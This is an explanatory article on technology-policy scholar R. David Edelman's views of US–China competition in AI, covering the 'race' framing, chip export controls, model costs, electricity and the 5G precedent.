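# R. David Edelman on US–China competition in artificial intelligence

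## Edelman and the Washington debate over AI and China

R. David Edelman is an American technology-policy scholar who worked on cybersecurity and technology in the Obama White House. He now holds posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and occasionally comments on the US–China rivalry in artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks the rivalry is real but that "race" is a poor word for it. He expects the United States to lead in innovation, though perhaps not in putting AI to use, and he wants the two governments to discuss the military risks even while they distrust each other.

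Edelman's work on China grew out of cybersecurity. At the State Department, according to Brookings' *R. David Edelman*, he was an analyst of Northeast Asian affairs, helped found the department's cyber office and became the lead American negotiator on cybersecurity at the United Nations. He was the first director for international cyber policy at the National Security Council, from 2010 to 2012 according to MIT Technology Review's *R. David Edelman*, and later handled technology policy at the National Economic Council until January 2017. At MIT he directs a project on technology, the economy and national security, and at Brookings he is a nonresident senior fellow of the John L. Thornton China Center. He is also a venture-capital partner and the founder of a firm that advises technology companies on geopolitics. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast,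 he recalled that every government job he held turned into a conversation about China, even when the subject was rural broadband.

His public record on AI and China is short:

- A few press quotations from 2018 and 2019, among them two in The New York Times' *Curbs on A.I. Exports?*, an article of 1 January 2019 on a proposal to restrict exports of AI technology.
- A seven-paragraph essay from about the middle of 2025 on AI and nuclear weapons, in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a collection by the institution's scholars.
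- The podcast already mentioned, of 23 June 2026, with two colleagues at the China Center: Ryan Hass, its director, and Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology. It holds his fullest statement.
- Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a shorter podcast of 1 July 2026, which he and Hass recorded at a United Nations conference on AI and security.

Nearly all of this comes from spoken remarks, and his figures are rough estimates. In June he guessed that four American technology companies probably have more free cash than the Chinese Communist Party can marshal for AI, and added that others could check the math. He put the American lead at three months, six, or 18, depending on whom one asks. His 2024 book is about cyber warfare. In a longer conversation, the MIT Center for International Studies' *précis Interview* (2019), he did not discuss China at all, but two habits of mind from it recur later.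 He credited the Trump administration for its first executive order on AI while acknowledging that it came with no new money, and he warned against "over-indexing" on what seems new about a technology. In 2026 he used the same verb about Americans and the AI race.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes compute, or computing power, which in practice mostly means advanced chips. Developers need compute both for training, when the model learns from data, and for inference, when the trained model is run to get answers. The difference matters for export controls, the government rules that ban sales of a technology to foreign buyers or require a license for them. Chan argued on the June Brookings podcast that American controls make it harder for Chinese labs to train large models. He was more open to the idea that Chinese-made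 chips could be good enough for inference, which AI agents use heavily because they run a model repeatedly during long tasks.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can. Much of the American argument depends on it, because anyone who believes AGI is near and decisive has a reason to care about a lead of a few months. Edelman doubts that anyone will be able to identify the day it arrives.

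A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that others can run and adapt the model. Edelman likened a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. The comparison slightly overstates how open most open-weight models are, because the recipe would include the training data, which many developers withhold. Edelman made this point himself a moment later. Elham Tabassi, in the Brookings collection, reserves "fully open-source" for models released with their data and code as well as their weights.

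The leading American labs sell closed models, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have won users abroad with open-weight models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, argued in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that China will probably stop giving away its strongest models.

### Keep the largest possible lead

People in Washington mostly agree that the United States is ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about what to do with the lead. The disagreement only loosely follows party lines.

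The case for making the American lead as large as possible goes back to a speech of 16 September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that the times no longer suited the long-standing American policy of staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors in sensitive technology, which he called a sliding scale. He argued that better chips give a country faster science, a stronger economy and a more modern military, and that each of those helps with the next. On that reasoning no fixed lead is safe, so "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Three weeks later the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China. Denying China technology was only one of the four parts of the strategy. Sullivan also wanted more public research money, easier immigration for scientists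 and closer work with allies.

Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, has since made the sharpest version of this argument. He made it in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, speaking as head of national security policy at Anthropic, which sells closed frontier models and competes with the Chinese labs. He argued, roughly, that Chinese technology companies can no longer refuse their government anything, so commercial AI in China will end up serving the military and the intelligence services. In his view, China has the engineers, electricity and capital it needs but lacks chips, which are the one thing Washington and its allies can withhold.

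Chhabra conceded that China will make its own. He saw almost no chance of stopping that, and said Beijing had decided to do it when the first Trump administration moved against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. His concern was the years before then, and he said, "We shouldn't try to make this a close race." Anthropic expected AI to become transformative within about three years, and Chhabra argued that a government that thinks this even 60 or 70 percent likely should plan for it.

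This is a bet on when transformative AI will arrive. If it arrives by the autumn of 2028, a temporary chip shortage in China could matter enormously. If it takes fifteen years, China may have its own chip industry well before then, and the United States will have used up its leverage early. Sullivan's own position is less vulnerable to a wrong forecast because he does not claim to know the date. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that powerful AI within a couple of years was a distinct possibility and a sound basis for planning, but that he did not think it inevitable even by 2030.

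Sullivan has also changed his position on the idea of a race. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he called the picture of a race to a finish line "misleading and counterproductive". He wrote that the contest has no end date, and that a country that invents first can still lose to one that manufactures and adopts faster. He still defended the chip controls, arguing that relaxing them would voluntarily give up a decisive advantage and that Chinese leaders had made domestic chips a top priority before the controls existed. One can therefore reject the race metaphor and still support the controls, so an argument against the metaphor is not enough to refute the policy.

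Edelman agrees with part of this view, although he dislikes the metaphor. He said in June that the United States must stay at the technological frontier "without question", and like Sullivan he counts the foreign scientists who want to work in America among its main strengths. He differs from Sullivan and Chhabra on denying China technology. In 2019 he told The New York Times that drawing a line between military and commercial AI might be impossible. In 2026 he wondered whether American restrictions had strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing, and said nobody may ever know. He did not call for lifting the controls in either podcast.

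### Build fast and sell American

The Trump administration talks about the race more than anyone. Hass opened the June podcast with clips of its leaders. Trump said the United States was leading China "by a lot". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said China was second and "trailing substantially". Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said, "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." Hass said officials often use this language to justify more energy production and less regulation of AI companies.

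In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed to cut regulation, speed up permits for data centers and export complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's adviser on AI, argued that if Americans refuse to sell, foreign customers will buy from Huawei. In this view, the winner is the country whose technology everyone else builds on, and the United States loses a customer each time the government blocks a sale. The administration had already rescinded Biden's January 2025 restrictions on exports of AI chips and model weights in May.

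Chhabra wants American technology to dominate abroad too, but he and Sullivan object to selling the best chips to China. Chhabra thought the hope that Chinese companies would stay dependent on American products went against all experience. Chinese firms, he said, buy a technology until they can make it, then push out the American supplier and go after its overseas markets. He challenged his listeners to name one sector where keeping China dependent had worked.

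Edelman has some sympathy with the administration's worry about who supplies the world. He sat in White House meetings on 5G, the wireless standard, and remembers security officials' despair at relying on hardware made elsewhere. He sees Chinese developers repeating the 5G strategy with cheap open-weight models. He listed two American advantages as deep capital markets and, for now, the lack of any agency review of models before release. He takes the energy problem as seriously as Burgum does. He said that getting new power onto the American grid takes a very long time, while China has spare capacity and is building more.

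But he told the June podcast that in the United States the race is mostly a justification that people attach to policies after the fact, and a week later in Geneva he called the arms race "an unhelpful frame". He also raised a problem for the export program. At the Munich Security Conference he had heard European officials worry about relying on American AI companies, because Washington might one day cut them off. They also had security concerns about Chinese models. A government that wants the world to depend on its technology has to persuade customers that it will not exploit that dependence, which presumably gets harder the more its officials talk of an arms race.

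### No single race

In his essay for the Brookings collection, Hass argued against treating the competition as a race to be won. He wrote that people who speak of winning assume the United States can control how fast China advances, and he thought it could not. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9.3 percent in 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. China graduates four times as many science and engineering students as the United States, and its government can invest heavily in the field. He therefore expected the two countries to run "side-by-side", with neither likely to gain a decisive edge, and he feared that leaders who see only a race will read every move by the other side as a threat. He thought Trump was unusually well placed to change the American mindset because Trump does not seem to fear looking weak on China.

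Hass's essay is more than a year old, and its key number dates from the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Hass also tied the race to Sullivan's 2022 speech, but Sullivan spoke there of a lead and a determined competitor and did not use the word "race". Not all of Hass's colleagues agree with him. In the same collection, Patricia Kim described the two countries as "locked in a high-stakes race" and argued that terrorists and rogue states with AI are the less predictable danger.

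Chan raises a different objection, which would hold even if the American lead were large. He says the two countries have different goals. In April 2026 he told a House committee (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*) that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", he said on the podcast, and want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings in March 2026, he described Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. He expects American labs to stay ahead in software and Chinese companies to innovate faster in robots and self-driving vehicles. He does not oppose export controls, which he thinks slow Chinese labs in the near term, and he wants the United States to keep a lead in a few narrow areas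 such as cyber capabilities.

On the podcast, Edelman immediately agreed with Chan that "race" is an oversimplification. He too emphasizes diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, government and households. But while Hass foresaw no decisive edge for either country, Edelman said that on pure innovation his money is on the United States "every time". He also thinks the idea of a race runs deeper in Chinese politics than in American politics, which is slightly at odds with Chan's account of a government that has other aims. The two views are compatible if Beijing is racing toward wide use of AI rather than toward AGI.

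Talking to Beijing is the issue on which Edelman is closest to all sides. Sullivan argued on The Cognitive Revolution that the United States should "compete like hell" while managing the competition through diplomacy, and Hass hopes for joint limits on harmful uses. Even Trump, despite talk of an arms race, agreed with President Xi Jinping in May 2026 to set up an official dialogue on AI, as reported in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts through Brookings, called this "real nonpartisan continuity" between administrations.

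## Is there an AI race, and what would count as winning it?

Edelman makes a political argument that the race is mostly an after-the-fact justification in the United States and is more deeply rooted in China. On the June Brookings podcast, he said that people in both countries use the idea to get things they want. He sees both an economic and a political imperative behind it in China. He thinks it catches on in the United States because the country does well when it has a rival, as it did with the Soviet Union. He doubted that the race motivates most American AI policy, though he granted that some people on both sides sincerely believe in it.

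Edelman gave few examples. The American half of his claim fits data centers and deregulation well, since the companies would want cheap power and light rules even if China had no AI industry. Chan noted that the American labs are racing each other to AGI, and that this drives their spending. The claim fits the chip controls poorly, since those rules exist because of China. They are a large exception, but they don't refute Edelman's argument, because he spoke only of the majority of American policy.

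The best evidence for the Chinese side of the race is in semiconductors. In the published text of his April testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan described "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build a largely self-sufficient chip supply chain. The program suggests that the Chinese government believes it has to catch up. But catching up in chips is different from reaching AGI first, which Chan says is not Beijing's goal.

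Even people who dislike the word "race" find it hard to give up. In June Chan said that the idea of a race "flattens everything", but a month later, in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, he introduced his subject as "the race between the U.S. and China". Alvin Wang Graylin is more consistent and much blunter. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he called it "complete BS" that America must run as fast as possible because China will not slow down, which is further than Edelman has gone.

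### No finish line

The usual candidate for the finish line of an AI race is AGI. Edelman doubts that anyone will be able to name the day AGI arrives, and he also thought one could argue that a form of it already exists. A government will struggle to plan around reaching AGI first if experts can't agree on whether anyone has reached it.

Edelman would rather ask who puts the technology to use, because "it's the diffusion of AI where the power actually lies". A lab could get a perfect score on every benchmark, the standard tests for comparing models, and win computing's highest prize with a system that nobody outside the lab can use. In his telling, American labs are chasing that prize, while the Chinese government and its labs pursue applications and wire up factories. He also thinks people neglect the question of whether companies will pay a lot for the technology.

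Chan told the House committee that closed models had made American companies far more successful than Chinese ones in direct revenue. Chinese developers do better where models are free or cheap. Chan reported that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, measures use in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the 30 days to 7 October 2026, more than any other model. A model from the Chinese company Z.ai came third.

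Both counts are skewed toward cheap and open models. Neither includes a bank that buys a closed model for its staff directly from an American lab, and neither measures what happens in factories, where the evidence is mixed. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but Chan described the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO as still experimenting with humanoids on their assembly lines. He also noted that many people regard the American companies Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving technology.

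There is good evidence that Beijing wants wide use of AI and that developers like Chinese models, but much less that Chinese firms already get more out of AI than American firms do. Edelman himself said only that American diffusion "might be slower".

### How big is the American lead?

Edelman's rough figures for the lead, from three months to 18, were not far off the published range:

- Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.
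- The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026.
- DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 was three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*.
- Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months.

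Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

Other analysts measure the gap in percent, which makes it look tiny. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in July, after a year in which it averaged 10 to 15 percent. By October, Bloomberg's figure was about 3 percent. But Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, when Bloomberg's figure was still several times higher. The figure depends heavily on which tests the analyst picks. Months are a more useful unit for measuring a lead, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test,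 and two models 3 percent apart in score can be half a year apart in release date.

In November the news about Chinese labs got worse. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 that month but did not, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An unnamed source partly blamed better American defenses against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

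These are forecasts, and that week Z.ai did release a smaller model that it says matches much larger ones. A lead of roughly four to nine months seems a fair estimate for models that outsiders can test. The lead could well grow in 2027.

### The 5G precedent

A few minutes after objecting to the word "race", Edelman compared China's open models to its 5G strategy and asked, "How did we lose the 5G race?" He blamed standards, manufacturing and a lack of major investment "at the time that mattered". Standards are the technical rules that let any phone work with any network, and a company that helps write them can build its own patents and designs into the system. Manufacturing capacity determines which companies can supply the equipment cheaply and in bulk. The timing of investment matters because a carrier that has bought one company's equipment will not replace it for years.

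Edelman noted that the United States did build 5G networks in a meaningful way. America therefore did reasonably well at 5G by the test of diffusion, but it lost the role of supplier. Edelman moves between these two ideas of winning without distinguishing them. A country could achieve one without the other, either by filling its factories with foreign models or by selling models to the whole world while its own firms hesitate to use them.

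The precedent only partly applies as a warning about who supplies the world, because the two countries' positions in manufacturing and investment have reversed. Advanced chips are the scarce hardware in AI, and China is the country that depends on foreign supply, although domestic chips took nearly 41 percent of its AI chip market in 2025. Chan reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned just over $53 billion across three years.

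Of the possible meanings of winning, setting the standard fits AI least well. Language models have no equivalent of the single global 5G standard, and a developer can often swap one model for another with modest software changes, whereas a phone company that switches suppliers has to send crews to replace equipment on its towers. Developers do become somewhat locked in as they adapt a model to their needs. On Hugging Face, adapted versions of Chinese models already outpace those of American ones.

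The closest parallel with 5G is the appeal of a cheap product to customers who don't need the best one. DW (2026) described the Chinese companies as prioritizing "good enough" technology, and Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their cloud services in emerging markets. The comparison is probably stronger for robots than for chatbots, because China's advantage in robots lies in components and factories, much as it did in wireless equipment.

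### Does a Chinese model cost 5 percent as much?

Edelman said that American companies tell him privately that they are uncomfortable running Chinese open models. He said they will do it anyway, because the models cost 5 percent as much as their American counterparts and the work doesn't require anything close to AGI. Airbnb is open about using one. Chan cited its chief executive, Brian Chesky, who said the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

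Suppose a firm pays $1 million a year for a closed American model. At Edelman's 5 percent, the same work would cost $50,000. Market prices vary more widely. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, publishes the average cost of one task in its benchmark suite. If the firm uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which cost $1.80 per task in July 2026, its $1 million buys about 556,000 tasks. The table shows what the same number of tasks would cost on other models.

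| Model | Country | Cost per task | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | $1.80 | $1,000,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | $1.04 | $578,000 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $0.94 | $522,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $0.32 | $178,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | US | $0.21 | $117,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | $0.04 | $22,000 |

The firm would pay about 2 percent of its old bill by switching to DeepSeek, so Edelman's figure is, if anything, too high for the cheapest Chinese models. It would pay 52 percent with Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model in the table. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $4 for its predecessor, K2.6. Chinese models were cheap partly because they were not at the frontier, and the discount shrinks as they approach it.

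The firm could also save most of the money without leaving American suppliers. OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost less per task in July than GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than an older small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above. In April, Artificial Analysis found that leading open-weight models cost between a half and a sixth as much as closed models of similar ability.

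So 5 percent is about right for a firm that moves from a top American model to a bargain Chinese one, but it is wrong as a general comparison of equivalent products. The firm in the example would save about $95,000 a year by choosing DeepSeek over Luna, and the salary of one engineer to run and secure the model could use that up. Prices also change quickly. By August DeepSeek had a new version of V4 Flash at about $0.028 per task, while the models that outperformed it cost from $0.40 to $3, according to a chart reproduced by Willison, a software developer and blogger. Chinese models still had little competition at the lowest prices.

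### Europe's two bad options

Price is not the only consideration for governments. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard Europeans worry that they could lose access to American models. A company that builds its product on a closed American model sends every request to the developer's servers. If Washington put export controls on the model, the developer could no longer answer those requests and the product would stop working. Edelman said Europeans had seen both the United States and China turn technological advantages into weapons, though he stressed that the two had done so in very different ways.

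An open-weight Chinese model removes that danger because the buyer holds a copy. If the buyer runs the model on its own machines, its data also stays there. Europeans still ask what risks they might be unable to detect, which is reasonable because almost nobody can interpret a model's weights by inspecting them. If Fedasiuk is right that China will stop giving away its strongest models, a country that relied on them would keep the copies it had but fall behind as newer models came out.

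Neither supplier has an advantage in trust, which gives the United States a reason to publish good open models of its own. Chan urged Congress to consider incentives for publishing them. Edelman said only that Americans are free to build open models too, and that many do.

### Electricity and unfinished data centers

Wide use of AI takes a great deal of inference, which requires electricity. Edelman noted that the industry now describes data centers by the power they draw rather than by their number of chips. Local opposition to data centers has added to the long wait for grid connections, and some companies have turned to generating power on site with natural gas. Edelman said that China burns dirty fuel too.

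The figures in Chan's testimony support his view that China has the advantage in electricity. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80 percent of it solar and wind. The International Energy Agency expects American data centers to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double their 2024 level and equal to an average draw of about 49 gigawatts. Solar and wind plants produce far less than their rated capacity over a year, but even at 15 percent of capacity, the ones China added in 2025 would average about 65 gigawatts, more than all American data centers are expected to need in 2030.

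Most of that electricity will go to the rest of the Chinese economy. Spare power can't replace missing chips, but it does help compensate for weaker ones. Huawei links large numbers of its chips into systems that perform well but use more power than comparable American equipment, which is less of a problem in a country with cheap, plentiful electricity.

Edelman advised watching how many data centers are completed. He said, without giving a count, that American companies have announced a huge number of projects but far fewer are on their way to completion, partly because of permits and partly because of money. Much of the money comes from the big technology companies' own cash, and some from pension funds, so a fall in the stock market could stop projects that already have their permits. He also thought America's deep capital markets might help it catch up on energy in a way China could not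 match.

### When a few months could matter

The most serious objection to Edelman is that a decisive breakthrough might come sooner than diffusion, which takes years. If AI speeds up AI research, the lab with the best model would use it to build the next one faster, while its rivals worked with weaker tools. Suppose, for illustration, that an American lab starts six months ahead and its models double its pace, while a Chinese lab continues at the old one. After a year, the American lab has made 24 months of progress and the Chinese lab 12, so the lead has grown from six months to 18. CFR suggested in its article on DeepSeek V4 that the gap may already be widening because American firms use AI to develop their next models.

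The record up to the summer of 2026 does not show a runaway lead. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. If the Chinese labs fall further behind in 2027, scarce chips and the crackdown on distillation may explain it without any feedback loop. Followers also get faster tools, but later. But people who worry about a runaway lead fear that a lab will keep its best system for its own research, and tests of public models would be a poor way to detect that.

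Edelman said he did not want to talk about recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, though he said the questions around it needed thought. Training a frontier model may cost $5 billion or $10 billion, which keeps most competitors out. If someone cut the energy needed for inference to 1 percent of what American models use, he said, that would be a "breakout moment" for applying AI. Such a sudden change could favor either country, but he thought Chinese labs had good reason to look for that kind of reduction, partly because of the chip controls.

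Cyberattacks are a more immediate case, where an average gap of a few months can hide a large difference in what models can do. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint test by the British and American government institutes. They tested models on 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that powers the Chrome browser. The most capable American models ran code of their own choosing, the most dangerous outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

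The tests were preliminary, the American models ran with their safeguards off, and the simulated network had no defenders. K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which suggests it could break into a small, poorly defended company once it had initial access. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the British institute had earlier found leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the institute also warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

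A lead of that length is useful if defenders use it to find and fix security holes before attackers have equally good tools. Edelman thinks AI could give defenders a major advantage, because so much software ships with flaws and so few organizations have talented security staff. But the hospitals and small firms he has in mind would have to adopt the tools within those few months, and getting ordinary organizations to move that quickly is again the problem of diffusion. He also noted that much of the new danger doesn't require a frontier model, because an ordinary one can produce convincing scam documents very quickly.

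Edelman concedes a good deal to those who see a race. He wants the United States to stay at the frontier, and he cares about some "very critical but narrow" national security applications. Chan gave the example of China being first to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos in cyber and using that capability against American defenses. In such applications, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, and "race" is a reasonable word. Edelman did not say how many of them there are. If cyber is nearly the only one, his case for diffusion holds across most of the economy. If AI research turns out to be another, his case is much weaker, because the country that leads in research could pull ahead in everything else.

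## Export controls, foreign talent and open research

On 19 November 2018 the Commerce Department published a list of "emerging technologies" it was considering for export controls and asked for public comment. The list, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), had 14 categories, from biotechnology to hypersonics. The AI category had eleven entries, including neural networks, computer vision, AI chips and AI cloud services. For any technology it chose to control, the bureau would have to require a license at least for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

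In Quartz's *The US could regulate AI in the name of national security*, published the same day, Edelman called the proposal "a shot across the bow, directed specifically at Beijing", meant to show how broad the restrictions could be. He seems to have read the list partly as a threat in the trade war. He said of controlling AI software, "It's like trying to restrict math." He also thought 30 days was unusually short for public comment. Others asked for more time, and the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the deadline to 10 January 2019. It received 245 comments, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

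He made his fuller case in The New York Times on 1 January. He doubted that anyone could separate military AI from commercial AI, and said that "the core of these technologies is international and freely available" and that neither country had a monopoly on it. The bureau had already conceded part of this, stating in its notice that it did not seek to control "fundamental research", and export law exempts public information anyway.

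Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, took a similar view of general-purpose software, comparing it to a machine shop in which engineers make specialized tools. Companies give the software away on purpose, so they have no reason to help the government stop copies from spreading. But Flynn thought the government could control some finished products, such as surveillance software, and that existing rules mostly covered them. The line that Edelman thought might be impossible to draw is easier to draw for these products than for the methods used to build them.

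His point about availability holds less well today. In 2018 companies published most of their AI research, but the leading American labs now keep their best models closed. The Biden administration issued a rule that tried to control the export of some model weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025 but did not formally remove the control on weights until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

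### Why chips are easier to control

Washington made chips the main target of its export controls on 7 October 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced limits on China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips.

The technology for making advanced chips is not freely available. Unlike a program, which anyone can copy for free, an advanced chip requires a factory full of machines that very few companies can build. Flynn reported in 2020 that American, Japanese and Dutch firms supplied 94 percent of the world's chip-making equipment. A single firm made the most advanced machines for printing circuits, producing a few dozen a year at $116 million each.

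Edelman's other objection does apply to chips, since the same processor can train a shopping assistant or a military system. The controls avoid the problem by restricting chips above a certain performance for civilian and military buyers alike. American companies lose civilian sales as a result. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay under the Biden limits, then took a charge of more than $5 billion when Washington restricted it too, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025).

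The government has changed its mind several times since:

- In July 2025 it told Nvidia that it would license H20 sales after all.
- In January 2026 it began to consider licenses for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers and testing by a third party in the United States.
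- In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licenses to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters.
- In November 2026 it restricted the renting of chips abroad.

The controls had left a large gap because a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data center without importing any. The Business Times cited a report that a firm named Speedmatrix ran such chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the new rule was meant to close this gap.

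Since 19 November, exporters have needed a license for chips they know will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, far fewer than a lab needs to train a frontier model. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The 2018 list included "AI cloud technologies", so the government took eight years to act on that entry.

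### Did the controls create what they feared?

In June 2026 Edelman asked on the Brookings podcast whether the United States had "created a self-fulfilling prophecy" by helping to produce the self-reliant competitor it was trying to prevent. The worry is that American restrictions, official statements and actions against particular companies made dependence on the United States look dangerous, which helped economic nationalists in Beijing gain influence and win support for an expensive domestic chip industry. Edelman granted that Xi would have talked about domestic chips anyway, but wondered whether Xi would have had the political support to pay for them.

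Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. In 2018, Task & Purpose's *The Most Important Challenge To Trump's Trade War With China* described a stronger domestic technology sector as a stated Chinese goal and said export restrictions could spur China further toward it.

Some of the evidence for that reply supports Edelman. Chhabra dates Beijing's decision to the first Trump administration's moves against ZTE and Huawei, but those were American restrictions too, and Edelman's question covers them. Flynn describes an even earlier case, in which export controls kept Intel's Xeon processors out of a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight, and its builders used Chinese-designed processors instead. It was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years. Intel lost the sale, and Chinese chip designers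 gained money and experience. Only what Beijing was already willing to pay for before American pressure began counts against Edelman, and the 2014 fund is better evidence of that than anything Xi said.

The controls probably mattered most by giving Chinese chipmakers customers. A lab that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to buy slower ones from Huawei. Once Washington blocks Nvidia's chips, the lab has to buy Huawei's, and its money helps Huawei develop the next generation. The 2025 Brookings commentary made a similar argument when it recommended selling China capable chips, though not the best ones, to weaken its incentive to build its own.

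Flynn had warned that controls on chips would backfire unless the United States first restricted the equipment for making them. In 2022 it restricted both at once. China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Netherlands can produce, and is trying to compensate by printing a circuit's pattern in several passes and by bonding chips together. Chan, who compared China's chip industry to "a Chinese fast train trying to catch a bullet train", doubts that any single Huawei chip will ever match Nvidia's.

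The controls therefore probably sped up China's chip program, but China still lacks the independence it wants. Lifting them now would not slow the program back down, because Beijing has little reason to trust that a future president wouldn't reimpose them.

### Scarcity and efficiency

The news from November supports Chan's view that the controls slow Chinese training. Moonshot reportedly fears that the interval between its major releases will double, which would mean three in three years instead of six. The Business Times reported that Z.ai's delayed flagship, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, could slip into 2027, partly because of the new rule. Data center operators in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. The evidence on Moonshot and Z.ai comes from anonymous sources and is largely forecasts, but Chinese labs were renting foreign chips, which suggests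 that their domestic supply was not enough.

Edelman thought that the chip controls, among other things, had forced Chinese labs to innovate toward efficiency. He said that, for spreading AI through the economy, efficiency could prove as important as being at the frontier. High training costs protect the leading American labs from competitors, so those labs may have mixed feelings about a discovery that would let anyone train a frontier model cheaply.

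In the most recent example, Z.ai says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. However, size is only a rough guide to the cost of running a model.

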